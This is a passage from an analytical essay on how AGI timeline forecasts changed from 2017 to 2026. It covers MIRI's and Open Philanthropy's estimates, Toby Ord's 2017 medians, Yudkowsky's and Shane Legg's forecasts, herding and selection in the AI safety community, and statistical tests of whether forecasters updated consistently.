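Other people shortened their timelines at about that time. This makes 2017 a good test of this view, because there were no large language models yet and anyone with a short timeline had relied on earlier evidence. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, calls this the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). As he remembers it, the scare happened mainly because a couple of leading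 machine-learning researchers who worked on safety began arguing for five-year timelines. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, had also frightened people. MacAskill thinks the researchers were remarkably insightful about scaling, but that their timelines were far too short. Many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill looked into the question that year and now thinks he got it wrong.

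That is a memory from eight years later, but MIRI published a statement at the time. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than before. It gave four reasons:

- AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it.
- AGI was getting more scholarly attention, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made it their stated goal.
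- Research groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best in a few months, without any large conceptual advance. Other human abilities might therefore need fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had thought.

Only the last of these is capability evidence. MIRI also put no number on the change. Its staff gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but they had no consensus, and their combined estimate still made it fairly likely that nobody would have built AGI by then. In response to the change, MIRI put more effort into relations with the existing AI companies and kept some new research private, partly to avoid speeding up AGI. So there is a dated record of Yudkowsky's own institute shortening its timelines early, though only modestly.

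That autumn Yudkowsky offered an explanation of why most people would move late. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) cited it as an account of the institute's new views. The essay draws on an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. People in company hesitate for fear of looking foolish if nobody else seems worried. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI. If he is right, people moved late because they were taking cues from each other, which also partly explains the long forecasts of those years.

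The best numbers from 2017 come from Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He asked well-known colleagues there (though not the director, Nick Bostrom) to draw a curve showing how likely AGI was to have arrived by each future year, without seeing each other's curves. Ord still had the curves in December 2025, when he sent Yudkowsky the eight median dates in a reply: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, even if any one person is left out. One of the 2034s was Ord's own. MacAskill had remembered it as 15 years, which would be 2032.

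In October 2025 the median on Metaculus's strong question was June 2033. Half of the people in Ord's exercise had given dates within two years of that back in 2017, before GPT-3, ChatGPT or anything else that later forecasters gave as their reason for moving. This strongly supports the idea that thoughtful people could have had short timelines much earlier.

Ord's account is weaker support for the idea that the evidence required short timelines. The eight medians span 55 years, although everyone worked in the same institute and had presumably heard the same arguments. Because of that shared background, the five medians clustered around 2034 may not be independent, even though people drew their curves separately. Ord doesn't say what definition of AGI they used. People have also been predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years for decades, so a group that said 17 years in 2017 may just have given the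 usual answer and happened to look good later. The researchers with five-year timelines had the same evidence and expected AGI around 2022.

The episode is also a problem for the second step of the argument. If timelines were this short in 2017 and the community's best-known estimate in 2020 was Cotra's 2050, the community did not move steadily in one direction. Some of the difference comes from Cotra's harder milestone, and some may come from who was speaking, since MacAskill's impression is that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than her report gave.

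### Was Open Philanthropy late?

Yudkowsky wrote his December 2025 post to check a belief he had been repeating in private. He thought that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford in particular, had reached long timelines and low estimates of risk by bad reasoning, and that people with these views had controlled a large share of the field's funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had real power over that money before ChatGPT. He ruled out internal debate and public statements that gave AGI a 10% chance by 2036. He compared those statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing that expert analysis gives a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week.

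Ord said his eight medians showed that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. The commenter titotal objected to the word "bad" because AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whose timelines were wrong. Matthew Barnett still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for Cotra's milestone of tenfold faster economic growth, and his own median was about 2045. If that milestone is the definition, people may not have moved late.

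Several people with inside knowledge replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One said that many Open Philanthropy staff had timelines under 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Another remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that discussing them openly would draw others into building AI without convincing them it was dangerous.

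A third reply concerned a report by Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative. Someone who had worked on the report's model said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, checking the results and dealing with feedback. The report was published two months after ChatGPT, so its date makes it look like a reaction to ChatGPT. Publication dates can make people seem to have changed their views later than they did, at least in organisations that review their work slowly or keep quiet about it.

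Open Philanthropy was also early compared with most forecasters outside the field. According to another commenter, Cotra's 2020 report predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that even outside forecasters had picked up on what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. He cited its contest for essays that might change its mind, saying all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. The commenter found it hard to believe that this had influenced the superforecasters, since they were much less bullish than Open Philanthropy's own staff, and thought it simpler to conclude that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

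### Credit for forecasts without numbers

Yudkowsky's critics doubt he can show that he was on time, even if most people were late. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always says a recession is coming, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. To earn credit, forecasts have to be recorded in advance, clear enough that people will agree on whether they came true, expressed as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky was mocking Metaculus users but had no forecasts on the site himself.

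Yudkowsky had said he didn't name years because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that AGI timelines are bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who regularly tells his readers they are doomed is not protecting their mental health.

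In the comments, Yudkowsky claimed one success. He said he had implicitly predicted that the Metaculus forecast would move again when he tweeted in April to ask what it would be in three years, and it did move within a month. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

A commenter called artifex made a better objection, which was that the Metaculus median jumps around so much that it's easy to predict a five-year drop at some point in three years. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years. Both happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 when artifex reported back. Since the median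 rose by seven years in two months, the forecasters weren't updating in an excruciatingly predictable direction, although they may still have been forecasting badly.

Yudkowsky's defenders mostly argued that he was claiming less than Jotto999 thought. Kokotajlo said that people can reasonably think their AGI forecasts are better than Metaculus's without claiming a good track record, and that he thought his own were better. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay. Rob Bensinger said it isn't extraordinary to claim that Metaculus is wrong about one very hard question. He treated Yudkowsky's early doubts as a small piece of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, but agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't get much public credit, because he hadn't said in advance how much too long the Metaculus timeline was.

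Yudkowsky also cites his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Hanson had expected AI that could use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before AI that could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had the better of the debate overall, but that a small team's AI suddenly taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions. Davis, who had brought up the Cyc example, warned that it is too easy to decide afterwards whose worldview had predicted events better.

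A few of Yudkowsky's commitments do have numbers:

- In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. A bet like this reveals little about his probability, since nobody could collect from Caplan after the end of the world.
- He gave AI a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025, so Yudkowsky was closer, though he had also thought it unlikely.
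- A public registry of bets showed two losses for him and no wins as of 2022. One of the losses was at odds of 1 to 20, where he stood to lose little.

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky also tweeted that AGI would take surprisingly long from there, and that people conceiving a child that month "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* worked out that this implies a median of about late 2028 for AI killing everyone. On that reading, Yudkowsky had a timeline all along, and it could turn out to be less accurate than Cotra's. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong. He had told Cotra that her premises were false and that neither of them knew the date. He had also told her that her timelines were too long, but only because she was entitled to ask in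 which direction he thought she was wrong. This is a reasonable way to criticise a model, but it doesn't show that he had used the evidence of 2016 better than the people he was criticising.

### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has changed his AGI forecast little since 2009. At the end of that year, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. He also gave a full probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, an average of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. JD Supra's *Shane Legg's Vision* reports that he reaffirmed the 50% chance by 2028 in a 2023 interview, after many other people had shortened their timelines in response to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

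In 2009, he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so hardware would no longer be the main obstacle. He looked to neuroscience for algorithms. The brain seemed to learn from reward much as some machine-learning systems do, and he guessed that within ten years researchers would have models powerful enough to do the work of the cortex. He did not mention language models, which went on to produce much of the progress. He had the general direction right, but it is hard to say that the evidence available in 2009 pointed specifically to 2028.

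In the comments, Carl Shulman questioned Legg's 90% confidence that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He argued that it needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect.

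His forecast has also changed more than the repeated 2028 date suggests. His 2009 range left at most a 10% chance of AGI arriving after 2036, while his 2011 figures left a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but the milestone is now an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years later.

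People remember Legg's forecast because it still looks plausible, and have less reason to remember forecasts that failed, such as the five-year timelines of 2017 or what Christiano called Yudkowsky's "insane pre-2002 predictions". With enough people naming dates, a few would have picked one around 2030 whatever the evidence. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early and mid-2000s it would have been unreasonable to be very confident that AI would advance quickly from human level to far beyond it, because the case for this still had large gaps. Early confidence in short timelines could also have been unreasonable, even if AGI does arrive in 2028.

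## The view that shorter forecasts spread from person to person

A third explanation is that people picked up short timelines from each other. On this view, a few respected researchers shortened their forecasts first, their friends and readers followed, and they all cited each new model as evidence. This could be true even if AGI does arrive soon, because a forecast that spreads for social reasons can still be right.

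The AI safety community is a likely place for forecasts to spread from person to person because its members read the same two forums, many of them know each other, and they get very little early feedback on their AGI forecasts. When Epoch AI scored the survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had done slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. According to Epoch AI, this is a large part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize.

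When forecasters must wait ten years to learn who was right, more immediate rewards can matter more to them than being right. A short timeline attracts attention and can help someone raise money or fit in. In *Broad timelines*, Ord describes people picking the short or the long side and gloating whenever new evidence favours their side. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US complains that people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the "right" answer.

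### Jessica Taylor's charge of a scam

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay titled "The AI Timelines Scam". She had been talking to a colleague about an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build it sooner. The colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

Taylor argued that predictions of imminent AI bring in money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union and failed. Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, a $400 million attempt to build AI, and American companies and the US Defense Department responded with their own programmes. By 1992 the project had missed many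 of its goals. Some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues may have exaggerated the threat to get more government support.

Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished their critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the field in 1965, colleagues working on AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. When Gary Marcus said in 2018 that he had long been pointing out deep learning's weakness at reasoning, several researchers replied that everyone knew this and asked what he would build instead. Taylor argued that if critics have to propose their own plan for AGI, every permitted criticism becomes another reason to expect AGI soon.

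She thought most people were fooling themselves rather than consciously lying, and she acknowledged that AGI might still arrive within 20 years.

Taylor's most recent example turned out to be weak, because two of the researchers who had criticised Marcus had expressed doubts about near-term AGI themselves. Zachary Lipton replied that he was considerably more sceptical about it than Marcus was, and Yann LeCun had repeatedly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Taylor added a note saying that she was describing the effect of the field's norms, regardless of what the critics believed about timelines.

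Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, objected that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Other commenters suggested reasons for such a bias. Researchers who remembered earlier AI winters feared losing funding again if the hype collapsed, and well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said AGI was far off. Alexander added that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the optimism of technology companies didn't explain their views. One reply was that nonprofits and universities have their own incentive, because a dangerous new technology creates demand for their advice.

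Nobody in the discussion measured either kind of pressure, so we can't tell from it which was stronger. Most of Taylor's evidence concerns companies, government projects and AI professors. The part closest to the safety community is her account of a well-regarded person in AI risk who had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI. One commenter suggested as a compromise that forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say roughly how much of it depended on reasons they wouldn't share, which would at least have let readers see how much they were taking on trust.

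Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had merit. That judgment looks weaker now. Six years later, a participant in the original discussion wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it. The incentives Taylor described may still have been real, but the progress since 2019 makes it harder to argue that people could only have reached short timelines by fooling themselves.

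### Ten people and their listeners

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspects that most timelines go back to about ten people. This could be true without anyone having bad motives.

Suppose a hundred people independently estimate a date for AGI, and their errors have a standard deviation of ten years. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of one year, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. If the hundred are instead repeating ten people's estimates, with ten of them repeating each one, the standard deviation is about three years. Someone who doesn't know about the copying will still think it is one year. Averaging also doesn't reduce any mistake that all ten share, perhaps because they relied on the same report.

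Clarke expected this to make people overconfident and lead the community to think it had mostly worked out the question. He also expected small groups to converge on similar timelines just because their members talked to each other most.

Evan Gaensbauer gave an example in the comments. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain threshold, though by 2022 he could no longer remember which one. They said they believed it because many smart people they trusted were saying it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. So the dozen opinions went back largely to one source. But Hassabis was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later. Gaensbauer's contacts had been passing on something close to private evidence, and anyone who dismissed it as gossip would have been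 less accurate. They were wrong only if they treated a dozen people's agreement as much stronger evidence than Hassabis's opinion alone.

In October 2022, Clarke also invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to rank the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded.

| Whom respondents named | How often |
|---|---|
| Themselves, meaning their own independent impression; Ajeya Cotra | Each at least twice as often as anyone below |
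| Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky | Each roughly twice as often, or more, as anyone below |
| Everyone else, including Metaculus | Less often |

The order barely changed when Clarke and his colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. They also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report in an Open Philanthropy group, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a group of his own.

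The results only partly support Clarke's suspicion. He had expected fewer people to name themselves and less variety among the other names. But he suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, which would mean more deference than the survey shows. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, since the community admires those who form their own views. One commenter suggested that the survey shows only whom people claim to defer to. The survey also could not measure how much respondents deferred to each person, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a view independent. The 91 respondents were volunteers and probably unrepresentative even of forum users.

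Still, the survey came two months after Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and anyone who had adopted her median would have moved ten years with her, whether or not they had read her reasons. Christiano, another of the most popular names, had helped to change her mind. A person who deferred to both of them and saw both as supporting shorter timelines would have counted some of the same reasoning twice. Clarke concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could move the community's beliefs more than he had thought.

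Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, described "anti-deference" in the comments on Clarke's post. He suggested that if Marcus says deep learning can't lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may become even more confident that AGI is close.

### Who joins and who stays

A community's average timeline can also get shorter without anyone persuading anyone. People who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to work on AI safety than people who expect it in 2090, who will probably work on something else.

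Suppose a group has 50 members who expect AGI in 2035 and 50 who expect it in 2060. If 25 of those who expect it in 2060 leave and 25 newcomers who expect it in 2035 replace them, the average forecast moves from mid-2047 to early 2041, and three quarters of the group now expect AGI in 2035. A new member would find a strong consensus, although nobody has changed their forecast.

Other fields have the same problem. One commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers in a general survey. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to take up the subject.

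The best recent figures on the safety community come from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, even if no one had adopted it. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045.

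The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 that spring. The institute's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, whereas the summit's includes physical jobs. Several summit attendees said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years. The 17-year gap between the two groups might therefore have been larger if both had been asked only about non-physical work, although the institute set a higher bar in other ways.

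Selection would produce a gap like this, as the commenter titotal pointed out. People who think AGI is very far away rarely become leaders in AI safety. People who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. But the attendees may also know more about AI, or may have persuaded one another, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show that selection caused a change over time. If the community has always attracted people with short timelines, its average forecast would always have been earlier than other people's, but it wouldn't have kept moving. For selection to explain the movement, it must have become stronger, or the newcomers must have had shorter timelines than the people already there. Testing this would require following the same people for years, including those who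 left.

The survey's critics thought the invitations made the selection worse. One commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by central figures who held those ideas, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The complaint about memos mainly concerned which risks deserve more money, so it matters less for the AGI dates than the complaint about invitations, which applies to both.

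The summit's answers look much closer together than the eight medians that Toby Ord collected from colleagues at Oxford in 2017, which ran from 2024 to 2079. Growing conformity could explain this, but so could the fact that the forecast dates are now nearer. The middle half of the summit's dates were between five and ten years away, so the later end was twice as far off as the earlier one. For Ord's colleagues, the range was roughly 16 to 27 years, a ratio of about 1.7. Relative to the time remaining, people in the middle of the group disagree at least as much as they did in 2017.

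### Complaints about the mood in 2025

In 2025 a writer on LessWrong criticised the forum's reaction to METR's paper on the growth of AI time horizons. The writer was surprised that no one else was making what seemed a fairly obvious point, and thought this raised questions about how the group forms its beliefs.

A sympathetic commenter suggested that more people agreed with the post than its writer realised, but that they found it hard to talk others out of believing AGI is coming. The commenter saw the community as a network of tightly connected clusters and thought timelines had become one of the things dividing them. The commenter argued that many people rely on a general feeling because it is hard to tell how a model's test score translates into useful work. They added that someone who thinks AGI may arrive in two years and kill everyone will find it hard to stay calm, and that fear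 then spreads through the network and reinforces itself. The writer agreed and regretted the post's combative tone.

This is a believable account of how the discussion felt to people who doubted short timelines. But it gives no example of anyone changing their forecast because of someone else's fear, and people can interpret a graph correctly even when they are frightened.

That same year, Valentine, another LessWrong writer, suggested that the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 felt much like 2025, with catastrophe still a few years away. He suspected that something in members' psychology, possibly very early childhood trauma, made them receptive to predictions of doom.

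One reader wondered how Valentine's argument could apply to *AI 2027*, since nobody would blame the psychology of LessWrong users if someone who had never heard of LessWrong had written the same scenario and got it wrong. The reader decided that Valentine was mostly explaining which predictions the community promotes, and only secondarily why forecasters make them. Selective promotion could shorten readers' timelines even if every forecaster worked carefully and alone. If people shared the alarming forecasts but not the dull ones, anyone who deferred to "what people are saying" would end up with a timeline shorter than the average forecaster's.

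Valentine deserves some credit for naming a date, since explanations based on people's childhoods are very hard to test. But the test is weaker than it looks, because AI could improve enormously by 2028 without causing a catastrophe, and readers would then disagree about whether the situation still felt the same.

### Did deference make timelines longer?

In a LessWrong exchange before Cotra's 2022 revision, Daniel Kokotajlo said that information cascades, in which people copy earlier opinions and ignore their own evidence, were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were. Most people who worry about this kind of herding assume instead that it made timelines shorter.

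The exchange began with an argument over what to call a long timeline. Kokotajlo wanted to use the term for anything over 20 years, because the people he found reasonable had medians between two and 40 years away. The other person objected that Cotra's report, the most thorough investigation available, gave a median about 35 years away. They said that presenting a much shorter view as the consensus without public evidence was exactly how cascades start. The two agreed to stop saying "short" and "long" and use numbers instead.

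Kokotajlo offered two pieces of evidence for his claim and called both weak. One was that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet about them, or were evasive about their reasons, for fear of helping someone build AGI. Taylor saw such secrecy as protecting short timelines from criticism, but on Kokotajlo's account it would have kept them from spreading. Kokotajlo added that the public considers short timelines crazier than long ones. This resembles the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky describes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

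The other piece of evidence was a poll in Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). He asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate the probability that someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. He wanted their "inside view", an estimate that set aside other people's disagreement and the reader's own possible biases. His own inside view was 99%, but he lowered it to 90% after allowing for unknowns and deferring to other people's judgment. This is a large change in the odds, from 99:1 to 9:1.

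The question was about computing power, but the answer affects the forecast date. Cotra's model implied an answer of 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% but accepted the rest of her model should have a median of about 2040 instead of 2050.

He had expected a lot of answers around 10% or 20% and even more around 50%, but he reported in the comments that everyone who had responded agreed with him. He later added that he had learned through conversations of at least a few people below 80%. One researcher he asked separately about much the same scenario said 70%. When he cited the poll as evidence about cascades, he said that people's inside views implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views, but he didn't say how much shorter.

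Even a large difference would show only that people adjusted towards longer timelines when they took others' views into account, not that they adjusted too much. Kokotajlo described his own inside view as "obviously overconfident", and moving from 99% to 90% was probably wise. The respondents had also just read his descriptions of five spectacular things people could build with the extra computing power, which may have raised their inside views.

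Cotra, by contrast, had felt social pressure to shorten her timelines in the same period. Both accounts could be accurate. The people around Cotra mostly had short timelines, while someone who knew the community mainly from its published work would have seen her estimate of 2050 and perhaps moved towards it. Whether deference lengthens or shortens a person's timelines depends on whom they defer to. A reader in 2021 whose own estimate was 2032 would have moved it later by deferring to Cotra's report, while a reader in February 2026 whose estimate was 2045 would have moved it earlier by deferring to the leaders at the summit.

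## How a shift caused by herding would differ from a shift caused by evidence

Suppose two forecasters move their median AGI forecasts from 2045 to 2035, one after studying benchmark results for a month and the other because three colleagues had moved theirs. A list of dated forecasts shows the same change for both. The list may still help distinguish herding from evidence, because someone who follows evidence shouldn't be able to predict her own next revision, while people who copy each other tend to move in a certain order and bunch together. Economists developed most of this theory for other purposes, such as judging oil price forecasts and explaining fashions.

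### Probabilities and median dates

Yudkowsky's complaint about predictable updating and Carlsmith's examples both relied on one rule: a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, with each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If *p*ₜ is her probability at time *t*, the rule is

E[*p*ₜ₊₁] = *p*ₜ

where E means the expected value given everything she knows at time *t*.

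The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2040, but not to median dates, which make up most of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next month doesn't depend on how long the world has already waited. Her median wait is ln 2 ÷ 0.05, or about 13.9 years, so at the start of 2026 her median date is late 2039. If the year passes without AGI, her median wait is still 13.9 years, and her median date becomes late 2040. She can predict in advance that the date will move one year later for every year without AGI.

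Her probability of AGI before 2040 does follow the rule. It starts at 50.3% and falls to 47.8% if 2026 passes without AGI. There is a 4.9% chance that AGI arrives during 2026, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50.3%.

The passage of time without AGI moves a forecaster's median arrival date later, by an amount that depends on the shape of her probability distribution. If she thought AGI equally likely at any moment in the next 20 years, her median would move half a year later in the first year. Waiting without AGI can never move the median earlier, so if it moves earlier, something else has changed her mind. A forecaster who keeps saying "2040" for five years may also have come to expect faster progress, even though her stated date has not changed.

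A median can also move in a predictable direction when news arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance to a fast world, where AGI arrives between 2028 and 2038, and 45% to a slow one, where it arrives between 2060 and 2080, with every date in each range equally likely. Her median is early 2037. If she then learns which world she is in, her median will move to 2033 in the fast world or 2070 in the slow one. The move to 2033 is more likely, but on average her median will move about twelve and a half years later. A consistent forecaster's median could therefore become slightly earlier most of the time and occasionally become much later.

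### Two tests of a series of forecasts

In a series of probabilities for a fixed event, one revision shouldn't help anyone predict the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had revised upwards tended to revise upwards again.

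Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) explain that economists usually read a positive correlation as smoothing, where forecasters spread their reaction to news over several revisions, and a negative one as overreaction. But smoothing can have several causes. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and suggested that forecasters absorb news slowly, avoid large jumps and may move towards a consensus. Someone who takes a year to accept a benchmark result and someone who moves a little closer to her friends' forecasts every month would both produce a positive correlation. In AGI forecasts, such a correlation would suggest that people moved late, but it wouldn't show whether they were herding.

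*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* ran a similar test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the crowd's probability rose one day, it tended to fall the next, probably because the figure is noisy when few people have forecast. The questions with the most forecasts had slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 from one day to the next, which disappeared after two days. This is reassuring about Metaculus's daily movements, but it is little help in judging AGI forecasts, where the accusation is that people were years late.

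A commenter there gave an example of a forecast that moves in one direction for good reason. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a zero will come up. The correct probability starts at about 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day until it reaches 0%. Anyone who looks only at the runs without a zero will see a steady decline that looks suspicious. AGI forecasts have the same selection problem, because every series so far comes from a world where AGI hasn't arrived. In such a world, the probability of AGI by a fixed date should fall over time unless other news raises it.

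The second test compares how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much she learns. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) defines movement as the sum of her squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when she is at 50%, and zero when she is certain. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

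The proof is short. If she revises from *p* to *q*, her movement minus her fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Before the revision she knows *p*, and her expected value for *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

Here is an invented series for the probability of AGI by the end of 2035:

| Year | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
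|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | | 0.0900 |
| 2022 | 12% | 0.0004 | 0.1056 |
| 2023 | 20% | 0.0064 | 0.1600 |
| 2024 | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 2025 | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.2400 |
| 2026 | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |

The forecaster's five revisions add up to 0.0418 of movement. Her uncertainty should have fallen by about as much, but it rose by 0.16, so movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 0.20.

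That still isn't good evidence that she made a mistake. The two quantities only have to match on average, and a consistent forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to a 20% chance of reaching 50% at some point. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single series would let us reject consistent updating with 95% confidence. For a forecaster who starts at 10% and is followed until the answer is known, the threshold is 1.64, about 39 times the movement in the table. Too little movement in a single series can't be evidence against consistent updating.

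The result also depends on where the drift happens. Suppose she continues from 50% to 90% in four equal steps. These add only 0.04 of movement, while her uncertainty falls by 0.16. The drift to 50% looks like too much movement and the drift beyond it like too little, although she may have been making the same mistake throughout. The test mainly detects a pull towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests would be better at finding a drift towards one particular outcome, which is the kind of drift people accuse the AI safety community of.

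Testing more series of forecasts would usually help. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. But a hundred people's forecasts of AGI by 2035 wouldn't provide a hundred independent tests, because they all depend on the same outcome. And since forecasts move somewhat too much even on ordinary political questions, some excess movement in AGI forecasts wouldn't point to anything special about the safety community.

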